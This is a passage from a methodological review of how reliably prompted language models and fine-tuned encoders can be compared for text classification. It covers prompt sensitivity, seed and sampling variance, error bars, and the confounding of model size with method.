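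They also measured how well the 12 templates agreed on the order of the models, using the average Spearman rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. On the multiple-choice benchmarks, both methods are available for the same four open models:

| Benchmark | Scored by label probability | Scored by a model judge |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 0.30 | 0.92 |
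| OpenbookQA (elementary science) | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 0.15 | 0.50 |

Scoring must credit a right answer when the model gives one, but it does not need a judge to do so. On MATH, a set of mathematics problems, Hua and colleagues used rules that match equivalent expressions, and agreement was 0.96 with either the rules or the judge.

The improvement on ARC-Challenge is convincing, but it is the best of the three. On GPQA Diamond, agreement was 0.50, so the choice of template still changed the order of the models a good deal. The four models had only 7 to 9 billion weights each, and there is no such before-and-after comparison for the commercial models on these benchmarks.

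Hua and colleagues also had people check one model's answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. For 73% of the questions, the answers were either all right or all wrong. They take this as evidence that templates have minimal impact. But on the other 27% of questions, and on 48% of those from GPQA Diamond, whether the answer was correct depended on the template. The average score can stay the same while this happens, because some answers become right as others become wrong, so the evidence that average scores are stable is stronger than the evidence that individual answers are.

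One objection to using model judges is that they are sensitive to their own prompts. When Polo and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini 100 versions of its judging instructions, the ranking of four models changed in 36% of them. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two small OpenAI models preferred the same response under two wordings of the judging prompt on only seven or eight of ten questions. But those judges were assessing the quality of open-ended responses. Checking a reply against a known answer is much easier, and Hua and colleagues got almost the same ARC-Challenge scores with GPT-4o-mini as the judge.

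Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, still found considerable variation with a model judge. They rewrote each of 12,000 instructions ten times and had Grok-4-fast score the replies. But some rewrites added irrelevant background or made the request vaguer. A worse reply to a vaguer request is weak evidence that the model is oversensitive to wording, so the study does little to refute Hua and colleagues.

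### Typos and paraphrases

A more serious challenge comes from Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, a study from Meta whose current version dates from October 2026. They altered the text of questions in six multiple-choice benchmarks without changing the right answers, and found drops in accuracy for Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 as well as for open models. Their abstract mentions drops of up to about 21%. The detailed results show that the kind of alteration matters a great deal. The table gives average accuracy on the unaltered questions and the number of points lost, without solved examples in the prompt:

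| Model | Unaltered questions | Lost to typos | Lost to the worst of three kinds of paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6 | 4.3 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 74.0 | 9.3 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.5 | 7.5 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4 | 7.5 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5 | 9.3 | none (scores rose) |

Every model except GPT-5 lost less than a point to paraphrases and between four and ten points to typos. The typos were heavy, since each word had a 50% chance of being selected and each character in a selected word had a 50% chance of being altered. Claude's largest loss, 6.5 points, came from runs of up to ten spaces inserted at random into the text.

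This narrows the disagreement with Hua and colleagues, who varied the instructions and the answer format but did not damage the questions. A bank's prompt template would not have half its words misspelled. Customers' messages might contain some typos, but a fine-tuned classifier would receive the same messages. A drop in performance from typos counts against prompting only if the fine-tuned model's performance drops less, so both need to be tested.

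GPT-5 lost 5.7 points to paraphrases, which looks like a counterexample. The figure comes from a single run with the model's reasoning set to minimal, and resampling the six benchmarks gives a 95% interval from 0.7 to 12.4 points. Under ten quite different alterations, including paraphrases, an added persona and extra spaces around punctuation, GPT-5's average accuracy was always between 68.3 and 70.4. Putting spaces, line breaks or quotation marks at both ends of the question left it between 73.2 and 74.8, close to the score on the unaltered questions. A similar loss from so many unrelated changes might reflect some other difference between the runs, and repeating them would show whether it does.

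Some of the losses among open models may come from how answers were scored. Romanou and colleagues let each model reason in free text but counted an answer only if it appeared in a marked field. With solved examples in the prompt and quotation marks around the question, Llama 3.1 8B scored 10.7%. That is below chance for questions with four or five options, which suggests that many replies lacked a readable answer.

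A single alteration to the prompt changed the order of six open models in 63% of cases, but any swap counts as a change, including one between two models with nearly equal scores. For paraphrases, the average rank correlation with the original order was between 0.84 and 0.89, roughly what two swaps between adjacent models would produce. Putting quotation marks or line breaks around the question changed the order more, with correlations of 0.63 to 0.67.

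Wording may matter more in classification than in exam questions, because the right label often depends on where a researcher draws the boundary of a category. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) reports an experiment with a prompt for labelling texts about investors. Swapping in synonyms moved the results by about 3 percentage points, which could have been chance. Rearranging the clauses moved them by 8 to 28 points compared with the other phrasings, although the intended meaning was the same. Shifts that large can change a conclusion, whether or not they make the labels less accurate.

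Researchers also need to separate the effect of a prompt's wording from the effect of the information it contains. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) ran 64 versions of a prompt, built from up to six components, and recorded how much the label of each text varied. A version that omits a component may give the model less information. A lower score for that version is then a reason to write fuller instructions, and not necessarily a sign that the model reacts to trivial changes.

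### Splitting the variance

Romanou and colleagues propose a measure of how much individual answers depend on the prompt. Each answer scores 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. For each item, *p* is the share of prompts under which the model gets it right. The variance of all the scores then splits into two parts:

total variance = item variance + prompt variance,

Var(Y) = Var(p) + mean of p(1 − p).

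Item variance is high when some items are easy and others hard whatever the prompt. Prompt variance is high when the same item is right under some prompts and wrong under others. Here is an example with four items and two prompts:

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Prompt B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Success rate *p* | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.625 |

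The item variance is the mean of the squared success rates minus the square of their mean: (1 + 1 + 0.25 + 0)/4 − 0.625² = 0.172. Only item 3 contributes to the prompt variance, which is (0.5 × 0.5)/4 = 0.063. The total, calculated from the unrounded values, is 0.234, and the prompt accounts for 27% of it.

That share does not measure how far apart the prompts' scores are. If we add four more items with the same success rates, but prompt B is the one that gets the uncertain item right, both prompts score 0.625. The prompt share is still 27%, because the model still answers a quarter of the items differently depending on the prompt. This is how Hua and colleagues can find stable averages even though answers changed in their human check.

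Romanou and colleagues put the prompt share at more than about 25% for the two commercial models and around half for most of the open ones. This does not mean that half of a model's score depends on the prompt. The share also depends on which alterations are included in the calculation, and theirs include the heavy typos. They ran each version of an item once, so the prompt term also includes random variation between runs, and they therefore describe it as an upper bound.

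### The worst, the typical and the best prompt

A study that tests many prompts still has to choose which score to compare with the fine-tuned model's. Mizrahi and colleagues argue that the choice should depend on what the user needs. On one of their tasks, finding a rhyming word, Falcon-7B and Vicuna-13B both scored 0.74 with their best prompts, the highest of any model, but averaged 0.17 and 0.15 over all the prompts. A paper could truthfully report either the best score or the average, and readers would get opposite impressions of the models.

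For a bank that will write one template and keep it, the relevant figure is the best prompt's accuracy, because the bank can try several prompts and discard the rest. However, the chosen prompt's score on the messages used to select it will be too high. Suppose 20 templates all have a true accuracy of 80%, and the bank tests each on a separate sample of 100 messages. The standard error is four points, so the highest score will on average be about seven points above the true accuracy. Mizrahi and colleagues advise checking the chosen prompt on new samples, which need labels, as do the messages used in the search.

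The best prompt is the fairest one for judging what a model can do. The mean or median score across prompts shows what to expect from a prompt that somebody writes and uses without testing, so it is better suited to a method claim about prompting as people ordinarily practise it.

Low scores matter when the people using a system write their own prompts. For users with no experience of writing prompts, Polo and colleagues suggest the 5% quantile, which is the score that 95% of the templates reach or exceed. They use the 95% quantile for what an expert might achieve. Quantiles are easier to compare across studies than the worst and best scores, which tend to move further apart as researchers try more prompts. The gap between the worst and best of 12 templates in one study is therefore not comparable with the gap for 200 templates in another.

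All of these figures depend on which prompts the researchers included in the pool. The mean over paraphrases written by GPT-4o may differ from the mean over prompts written by bank employees, and Polo and colleagues leave open how to choose the pool. Researchers can also deliberately select prompts that give the result they want. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) considers a researcher who can pick any combination of model and prompt for this purpose. Publishing the full distribution of scores makes such selection harder to hide.

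A fair comparison puts comparable effort into the prompt and the fine-tuned model. Comparing the best of 50 prompts with an encoder fine-tuned on default settings favours prompting, while comparing a first attempt at a prompt with a carefully tuned encoder favours fine-tuning.

### When a gap is too large for the prompt to explain

The result is clearest when the two sets of scores do not overlap. In *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026), researchers fine-tuned 12 models to produce random numbers from a stated distribution, then tested the original and fine-tuned versions with four versions of the prompt. For every model, the fine-tuned version made smaller errors with its worst prompt than the original did with its best, so no choice among those four prompts could reverse the result.

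Most comparisons with an encoder report one or a few fine-tuned scores and a range of prompted ones. If the encoder beats every prompt tested, the number of prompts affects how surprising it would be for another to beat the encoder. Suppose 13 templates are drawn at random from the same pool, so that each is equally likely to be the best. For the first 12 to fall short of the encoder and the thirteenth to beat it, the thirteenth must be the best of them, so the chance of this is at most 1 in 13, or about 8%. If only one template has been tested, the corresponding limit is 50%, so one failed prompt is weak evidence about the next. The calculation does not cover a prompt found by deliberate search, which is not a random draw.

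Trying prompts that differ in content is a stronger test than trying paraphrases of one prompt. In *AIn't Nothing But a Survey?* (2025), researchers classified answers to a German survey about why people take part in surveys. They prompted a GPT model with a simple instruction, with descriptions of the categories and with solved examples. Fine-tuning the same model raised macro F1 to 0.87, 16 points above the best of the three. Three approaches are not many, but they cover what most people would try first. Rewording the best prompt would have to add 16 points to match fine-tuning.

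By this standard, several of the differences between prompted and fine-tuned models are too small to show which method is better. Claude Sonnet 4.5 trailed the best encoder by about three points on both SST-2 and news topics. Each task used only one zero-shot template, and a difference of a few points between templates could reverse either result. The gap of almost 15 points on tweets is harder to judge, because it is much larger than the paraphrase effects in *Brittlebench* but within the range that the investor prompt produced. Prompt wording is unlikely to explain the 35-point gap by which Jev trailed when choosing among 352 types of relation.

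## What does a single run leave out?

Scores can change when a researcher repeats a comparison, even if the prompt, models and labelled examples stay the same. The encoder starts training from different random numbers and ends with different weights, and the prompted model may give a different label for the same message. Both systems' scores also depend on which messages are in the test set, and repeating the run on the same messages does not reveal that source of error.

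Few papers report any of this. Bean and colleagues found that 16% of 445 papers introducing language-model benchmarks between 2018 and 2024 used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. They did not separately count papers that compare prompting with fine-tuning, so the share among those may differ.

### Training the same classifier twice

*Performance Consistency of Learning Methods for Information Retrieval Tasks* (2025) lists what the seed influences in a BERT-type model. The seed affects the initial weights, which in a Banking77 classifier include the random numbers in the 77 rows of the new top layer. It also affects dropout, which switches off a random part of the network at each training step, and the order of the training examples. The order matters because each batch moves the weights a little and the next batch starts from where they ended up. Simpler classifiers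 such as logistic regression have almost none of this variation, and the same data give the same classifier each time.

A paper that reports results from three seeds may not have varied all of these. In *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026), a study of models for images and text, the seed changed the initial weights and dropout, but all three runs saw the data in the same order. The paper therefore calls its standard deviation a lower bound. Leaving out data order may understate the spread only slightly. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) trained small language models from scratch, five for each kind of randomness, and measured the spread in their prediction error. The standard deviation was 0.0076 when only the initial weights varied, 0.0072 when only the data order varied, and 0.0082 when both did. If the variances from the two sources added, the last figure would be about 0.0105.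 Five runs give only a rough estimate, and fine-tuning may behave differently from pretraining.

Changing the seed does not change which examples are in the training set. A bank that had labelled a different 770 messages would get a different classifier. For BERT trained on limited data, *On Sensitivity of Learning with Limited Labelled Data* (2024) measured the effects of training sample choice and data order separately, and each was between one and three points on three tasks. Comparisons that use a dataset's published training set omit the variation due to sample choice.

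How much seeds matter depends on the task. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, fine-tuned RoBERTa-large with five seeds on each of 13 English tasks. The standard deviation of the score (which they label a variance) was 0.07 points for recognising duplicate questions and 18.22 for one version of RTE, a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. The average accuracy on that version was 69.6%. Three runs at about 84% and two at about 47%, which is roughly what guessing would score, would produce these figures. If that is what happened, two runs failed outright and the other three scored about the same. A careful user would notice such a failure on held-out examples and train again, so 18 points overstates the risk in practice. Researchers who trained once and did not check could still publish the failed run as their supervised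 baseline.

Individual answers change more from run to run than average accuracy does. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, the standard deviation of accuracy was only 0.24 points, but any two runs gave different answers to about 5% of the questions. Zhou, Savova and Wang's main example of this effect is a different task, MRPC, but their figure for it cannot be right. They report that average accuracy was 90% and that pairs of runs were both correct on 52% of items. Two runs that are each correct on 90% of items must both be correct on at least 80% of them.

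### Why one winning run does not show which method is better

In a classic demonstration from before BERT was widely used, Reimers and Gurevych (2018) compared a method with itself in *Why Comparing Single Performance Scores Does Not Allow to Draw Conclusions*. For each of seven tasks of marking names, events or phrases in text, they trained 100,000 networks of an older type, the BiLSTM-CRF, with the same code and settings. They then randomly divided the networks into two groups and treated the groups as rival methods.

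With the usual threshold of 0.05, a significance test should find a difference between two identical methods about 5% of the time. In comparisons of single runs, the test found one in 10.7% to 34.5% of cases, depending on the task. Careful researchers often train many networks for each method and keep the one that scores best on a separate development set. With 50 networks per side, the test still found a difference in 9.4% to 29.1% of cases, partly because a network's development score was a poor guide to its test score.

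The significance test was working properly. It estimates whether one trained network would beat another on more text, and often one would. The mistake is to credit the method for the difference, since here both networks were trained with the same method. A claim about a method therefore needs results from several training runs.

Results for newer models are more mixed. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared pairs of language models that differed only in their training seed. On one question-answering test, more pairs differed significantly than chance in the choice of questions would explain. On HellaSwag, where models choose the most plausible continuation of a passage, fewer pairs did than chance would predict. So a researcher cannot know in advance whether an ordinary significance test accounts for the effect of the seed.

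### Asking the same question twice

A prompted model with fixed weights has no training seed, but its answers can vary when the software picks each token at random. The temperature setting controls how random the choice is. At a temperature of 1, the software draws a token according to the model's probabilities. At any other temperature *T* above zero, it first raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to add up to one. If the model gives "card_arrival" 70% and "lost_or_stolen_card" 30%, treating each label as one token, a temperature of 0.5 changes the probabilities to 84% and 16%. At a temperature of zero, the software always takes the most probable token.

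Multiple-choice questions are close to classification because the model picks one of a few fixed answers. In *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025) asked several open models each question from a cleaned-up version of MMLU ten times. They called a model consistent on a question if it gave the same answer at least nine times.

| Model | Temperature | Questions answered consistently | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between runs |
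|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 0.3 | 79% | 64.5% | 0.2 points |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 1.0 | 50% | 61.6% | 0.3 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.3 | 98% | 80.5% | 0.1 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.0 | 94% | 80.5% | 0.1 points |

At the higher temperature, the small model was inconsistent on half the questions, yet its accuracy hardly changed between runs. The software draws each answer separately, so lucky and unlucky draws nearly cancel over thousands of questions. The larger model was far more consistent. These models are small or old by the standards of late 2026, but the cancelling does not depend on the model.

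Results vary more from run to run on long tasks. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 complete records of models trying to repair software. The tasks were the 500 real software faults in SWE-Bench-Verified. Three models each worked in two software environments at two temperatures, with ten runs per combination. The best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Two runs on the same fault often diverged within the first few percent of the text, and the small early differences grew into different repair strategies. A classifier that replies with only a label has no later steps in which differences can grow, so these figures are probably too high for sorting messages. They are more relevant to models that write out long reasoning before they choose a label.

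### Why the answers vary at temperature zero

In one of the agent study's environments, ten runs of Qwen3-32B ranged from 19.8% to 25.2% at temperature zero, where a model should in theory give the same answer every time. Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026), in *GYROval*, quote a warning in Anthropic's documentation that identical inputs may produce different outputs even at this setting.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traces the cause to the way computers add. They store numbers to a limited precision and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. A machine that keeps only three digits, for example, rounds 1,230 plus 23.4 to 1,250. In an extreme case, computing 0.1 + 10²⁰ − 10²⁰ from left to right gives 0, because 0.1 + 10²⁰ rounds to 10²⁰. Doing the subtraction first gives 0.1.

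Other users' requests can change the order in which a server adds numbers. The server processes requests that arrive together as a batch, and the batch's size affects how the software divides long sums among the processor's cores. A busy server may therefore compute slightly different probabilities for the same prompt than a quiet one. The difference is usually too small to matter, but if two tokens are almost tied, it can change which one ranks first, and all the later text then follows from a different token.

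Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The company then rewrote the software so that the order of the additions no longer depended on the batch, and all 1,000 texts came out the same. In a separate test with a smaller model, this change increased the running time from 26 to 42 seconds. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% for another implementation. Researchers who run open models themselves can choose to accept the slowdown, but users of a commercial service depend on what the provider offers.

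For one-word labels the effect is probably small. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) ran four models with 8 to 12 billion weights on several kinds of processor, changing only the other prompts in the batch. Token probabilities varied noticeably when they were between 0.1 and 0.9, and much less when they were close to 0 or 1. So labels are likely to change only for messages that don't clearly fit one intent. Fu and colleagues also expect models that give shorter answers to be less affected, because the text has fewer places to diverge.

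### The test set is a sample too

Even if both systems gave identical answers every time, their scores would depend on which items are in the test set. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the items as a random draw from a much larger population of possible items. For a bank, that population would be all the messages its customers might send. With *n* items and *R* runs on each, the uncertainty in a system's score has two parts:

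variance of the score = (variance between items + answer noise / *R*) / *n*.

The variance between items corresponds to Romanou and colleagues' item variance. Answer noise is the average variance of repeated answers to the same item. More runs reduce only answer noise, while more items reduce both.

The formula also shows why Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise. If a model's chance of answering correctly at a temperature of 1 is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across a set of true-or-false questions, the variance between items is 1/12 and the answer noise is 1/6, for a total of 1/4. At temperature zero, the model always gets an item right if its chance was above one half and always gets it wrong otherwise. The answer noise disappears, but the variance between items rises to 1/4. A single run is therefore as uncertain as before, and averaging repeated runs no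 longer reduces that uncertainty.

A lower temperature can also change the average score. In the agent study, DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of the tasks at a temperature of 1 and 20.4% at zero in the same environment. Researchers should therefore test a model at the temperature people will use.

### How much can repetition buy?

Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured both parts of the formula. They gave 16 models 99 recent programming problems, with two prompts and five runs per prompt, mostly at a temperature of 0.3. On average, a model's five runs either all succeeded or all failed on about 80% of the problems, so repetition could remove little noise. Even unlimited runs would have narrowed the confidence interval by only 14% for the median model and 23% for the most variable one. With intervals calculated correctly, 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbours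 in the ranking were too close to separate.

They also describe the common mistake of calculating the error as if the 495 results from five runs on 99 problems came from 495 different problems. For predicting performance on new problems, this made the interval only about half as wide as it should have been.

Wang views repetition much more favourably. Wang estimates that with one answer per problem on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models must differ by about 8 points for the difference to be significant. Averaging many answers per problem lowers that threshold to 2 to 4 points.

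Zhou, Wen and colleagues calculated how far repetition narrows the interval for a single model's score, whereas Wang studied the difference between two models on the same items. If both models find the same problems hard, much of the variance between items cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. The answer noise does not cancel, because each model's draws are independent, so it makes up a larger part of the remaining variance and averaging over repeated runs helps more. Wang found that answer noise was usually the larger part at temperatures from 0.7 to 1, but on one test of reasoning about code it was the smaller part at 0.2.

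Neither study compared a prompted model with a fine-tuned encoder, but such a comparison is probably closer to the less favourable case. The encoder has no sampling noise once it is trained, and a prompted model that answers with a short label often puts nearly all its probability on that label. The two systems are also less alike than two large generative models, so they may share fewer hard items, and less of the variance would cancel.

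Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, points out that adding test items does not reduce the variation that comes from the choice of prompt or model judge. An interval that ignores this variation becomes narrower and more misleading with every added item. In two of Messing's applications, rating the safety of replies and the ideology of texts, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% too small. In the safety ratings, most of the missing error came from disagreement between judges, a problem that classification against fixed labels avoids. On MMLU, which has fixed answers, the items accounted for about 80% of the variance and four prompt wordings for less than 3%. Asking each question three times instead of spreading the calls over more questions and prompts made the error 1.6 to 2.4 times as large.

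### A three-point lead, worked through

Suppose a fine-tuned encoder and a prompted model label the same 500 messages. The encoder gets 425 right and the prompted model 410, a lead of 3 points. Their answers divide as follows:

| | Prompted model right | Prompted model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model right | 375 | 50 |
| Fine-tuned model wrong | 35 | 40 |

The encoder's lead comes entirely from the 85 messages that exactly one system gets right. Each message scores +1 if only the encoder is right, −1 if only the prompted model is right, and 0 otherwise. The mean of these scores is (50 − 35)/500 = 0.03, and their variance is 85/500 − 0.03² = 0.169. The standard error is √(0.169/500) = 0.0184, or 1.84 points, which gives a 95% margin of 1.96 × 1.84 = 3.6 points. The interval for the encoder's lead runs from −0.6 to 6.6 points, so the prompted model might be slightly better.

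This analysis is paired because it compares the two systems message by message. A reader who knew only the two accuracies, 85% and 82%, would have to treat the scores as independent, and the standard error would be 2.35 points and the margin 4.6. Readers can calculate the narrower paired margin when a paper includes each system's answer to every item.

So far the calculation concerns one trained encoder and one prompt. To say something about the methods, we have to allow for other prompts and seeds. Suppose that changing the prompt shifts the prompted model's accuracy with a standard deviation of 2 points, and that changing the seed shifts the encoder's with a standard deviation of 1. If the sources are independent, their variances add:

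√(1.84² + 2² + 1²) = 2.90.

Averaging over ten prompts and ten seeds divides each of the last two variances by ten. The table assumes that the average lead stays at 3 points.

| Test items | Prompts and seeds | Standard error | 95% margin | Interval for the lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | Variation ignored | 1.84 | 3.6 | −0.6 to 6.6 |
| 500 | One of each | 2.90 | 5.7 | −2.7 to 8.7 |
| 500 | Ten of each | 1.97 | 3.9 | −0.9 to 6.9 |
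| 5,000 | One of each | 2.31 | 4.5 | −1.5 to 7.5 |
| 5,000 | Ten of each | 0.92 | 1.8 | 1.2 to 4.8 |

Only the last design is precise enough to show a difference between the two methods. With 500 messages, even an unlimited number of prompts and seeds would reduce the margin of error only to 3.6. With one prompt and one seed, ten times as many messages would still leave a margin of 4.5. Any estimate of the break-even point, the number of labels at which fine-tuning overtakes prompting, has the same uncertainty.

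The calculation assumes that the messages are independent draws, which fails if many come from the same customer or copy the same complaint. Miller gives a real example from DROP, a test with several questions about each passage, where allowing for the grouping raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34. The calculation also treats the prompts and seeds as random draws from the sets that the researcher wants to generalise to. Finally, it assumes that the effect of the prompt is independent of the effect of the seed, which is reasonable because the encoder never receives the prompt.

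The sum must also count no variation twice. Wang distinguishes random draws that affect each item separately from a training seed, which can shift many items together. The paired standard error already includes the item-level variation, because it helps determine on which 85 messages the systems' results differ. The 2 points and 1 point in the example must therefore include only the shared shifts. Taking them from the raw spread of scores on the same 500 messages would count some noise twice and make the margin too wide.

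The table also keeps the 1.84 points fixed, although averaging several runs would reduce any part of it that comes from noise in the model's answers. With ten prompts and ten seeds on 500 messages, the margin would fall below 3 points only if this noise made up about half of the variance behind the 1.84 points. That is possible for a model that reasons at length at a high temperature, but unlikely for one that answers with a short label and nearly always gives the same one.

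In practice, nobody knows the standard deviation between seeds in advance, and three runs give a poor estimate of it. If three runs give a standard deviation of 1 point, the 95% interval for the true value is about 0.5 to 6.3 points, assuming normally distributed scores. If ten runs give the same standard deviation, the interval is about 0.7 to 1.8 points.

Repeats also do not correct a biased design; they make the score more precise without bringing it closer to the right value. If a script reverses the two labels between prompt and score, as may have happened in Bucher and Martini's anger task, a hundred runs will all give about the same wrong accuracy, with a very small standard deviation. More runs would not fix the score either if a researcher used the test messages to choose the prompt, or if those messages differ from the ones the bank receives.

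## Do results from small or older models hold for larger and newer ones?

Most published comparisons fine-tune a small model and prompt a large one. When the small model wins, the labels may have helped it a great deal, or the large model may have been a poor one to prompt. Using more seeds or test messages cannot show which explanation is right. This matters to later readers because most of them will be choosing among models that did not exist when the researchers ran the comparison.

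*Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?* (2026), a guide for political scientists, is an example of how easily the effects of method and size can be confused. In its comparison, ConfliBERT, a fine-tuned encoder with 110 million weights, scores higher than a prompted DeepSeek V3.2, which is about 6,200 times as large. The guide plots score against size, finds a downward slope, and concludes that fine-tuning "overwhelmingly dominates model scale". But the very large models in the plot are all prompted and the smallest are fine-tuned, so the plot would slope downwards even if size helped prompted models a lot.

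### Four scores instead of two

To separate the effect of method from that of size, a study needs at least four scores, from a small and a large model each tested with prompting and with fine-tuning. Comparing one model's two scores shows how much training on labels changes performance at that size. Comparing the two models under the same method shows the effect of size, either without labels (prompting) or with them (fine-tuning).

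The usual comparison takes only two of the four scores, from opposite corners of the table. Its result is a difference between two effects:

small fine-tuned − large prompted = (small fine-tuned − small prompted) − (large prompted − small prompted).

The first bracket is the gain from fine-tuning the small model, and the second is the gain from size when prompting. A lead of 5 points might be 10 minus 5 or 60 minus 55. The forecasts differ greatly, because in the second case a slightly larger prompted model could reverse the result.

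Fodeh, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *PVminerLLM*, ran the full design on 1,137 messages and survey responses, most written by patients. The model must copy out each passage that reveals something such as money worries or a wish to share in a decision, then assign it one of 8 codes and one of 26 sub-codes. The table shows F1 for the sub-codes, pooled over all labels, so common labels count for more.

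| Model | Prompted, no examples | Prompted, two examples | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 2.0 | 17.3 | 72.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 13.2 | 27.6 | 74.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.8 | 38.0 | 77.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 43.7 | 51.2 | 80.7 |

The usual comparison, between the fine-tuned 1.5B model and the zero-shot 70B one, would show the smaller model ahead by 28 points. That lead is the 70 points that fine-tuning adds to the small model minus the 42 that the larger size adds under zero-shot prompting. After fine-tuning, the same increase in size adds only 9 points. The smallest model comes from a different family, but the pattern is the same within the Llama models, where going from 3 to 70 billion weights adds 30 points with prompting and 6 with fine-tuning.

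Some of the low prompted scores probably reflect trouble with the output format more than trouble understanding the messages. With a minimal prompt, Llama 3.1 8B scored 50 on finding the right passages but exactly zero on both codes and sub-codes. A more detailed prompt raised its score on codes to 47. The same change added 16 points to the 70B model's sub-code score, so better prompts could still raise the prompted scores in the table. Matching the fine-tuned 70B model would require another gain more than twice that size.

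### How prompted scores change with size

Aarab's benchmark covers prompted models on 22 English datasets, but no models fine-tuned on those datasets. It can therefore show how model size affects prompting results, but not whether prompting outperforms fine-tuning.

| Model | Weights | Macro F1, all tasks | Sentiment | Intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.13 |
| Gemma 3 | 1 billion | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.24 |
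| Llama 3.2 | 3 billion | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.41 |
| Phi-4-mini | 3 to 4 billion | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.37 |
| Qwen3 | 4 billion | 0.65 | 0.88 | 0.40 |
| Qwen3 | 8 billion | 0.66 | 0.90 | 0.48 |
| Mistral Nemo | 12 billion | 0.67 | 0.84 | 0.46 |

The smallest model scores no higher than a BERT not trained for classification, which scores 0.30. A researcher who tested only the smallest model would conclude that zero-shot prompting hardly works, but the result would be weak evidence of how well it works in models 40 times as large.

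Aarab describes a sharp rise between 3 and 8 billion weights. Most of that rise comes from a change of model family, since Qwen3 already scores 0.65 at 4 billion. Part of the difference between families may also come from the scoring method, which takes the most probable option label as the model's answer and can get that answer wrong. Llama 3.2 scores 0.46 on sentiment, about what guessing would give, even though a model trained to follow instructions can probably tell a good review from a bad one.

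The largest model, Mistral Nemo, has 12 billion weights because Aarab was interested in models that are fast and cheap to run. The results cannot safely be extended to larger models. Between the smallest and largest models, each tenfold increase in size adds roughly 0.24 to macro F1 on average. At that rate, a model 100 times the size of Mistral Nemo would score 1.14, but the maximum is 1. The two Qwen3 models suggest a rate of only 0.01 per doubling, which would give about 0.74. The leading commercial models are hard to place on such a line because their developers rarely disclose the number of weights.

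A few results from other studies suggest that performance changes little with size above 10 billion weights, at least within one generation. In *LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers* (2026), Gemma 4 with 31 billion weights was the most accurate open model, but Qwen 3.5 with 9 billion was close behind, at an accuracy of about 0.75. *Do You Even Need More Data?* (2026) reports three sizes of Qwen3 on 32 classification tasks that use tables of data instead of texts. It measures performance by ROC-AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing scores 0.5. Qwen3 scored 0.63 at 1.7 billion weights, 0.70 at 8 billion and 0.71 at 14 billion. A specialised model with 16 labelled examples scored 0.75, so a study that tested only the smallest Qwen3 would have found prompting much further behind than a study that tested either of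 the larger two.

Larger models sometimes score lower. In *Long Live Fine-Tuning*, a study of Reddit users' responses to misinformation, Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached a macro F1 of 0.42, while the cheaper Haiku 4.5 reached 0.50 with the same labels. *Small Language Models are Good Too* (Lepagnol, Gerald and colleagues, 2024), an older survey of 72 models with between 77 million and 40 billion weights, found no significant correlation between size and zero-shot score on 10 of 15 datasets. But the survey mixed architectures, and models with and without instruction training, so differences between families could easily have hidden an effect of size. The survey is therefore weak evidence that size does not matter, though it is better evidence that size is a poor guide to a model's score.

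### One large model, prompted and fine-tuned

The German survey study, *AIn't Nothing But a Survey?*, compares prompting and fine-tuning on the same large model, GPT-4o. Fine-tuning on 4,048 answers that experts had sorted into 22 categories raised macro F1 to 0.87, 16 points above few-shot prompting. The researchers tested the fine-tuned model on another 1,024 answers, using the same bare prompt as in the zero-shot condition.

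Much of the gain from fine-tuning came from answers that give no real reason. The experts had filed "don't know", "xxx" and blank answers under "no reason", but the prompted GPT-4o returned no usable category for more than 60% of the answers in that group. After fine-tuning, it left only four answers in the whole test set unclassified. Six other categories also improved a lot, and the rest improved slightly. Adding category descriptions to the prompt had hardly changed GPT-4o's overall score, so missing definitions alone don't explain the gain.

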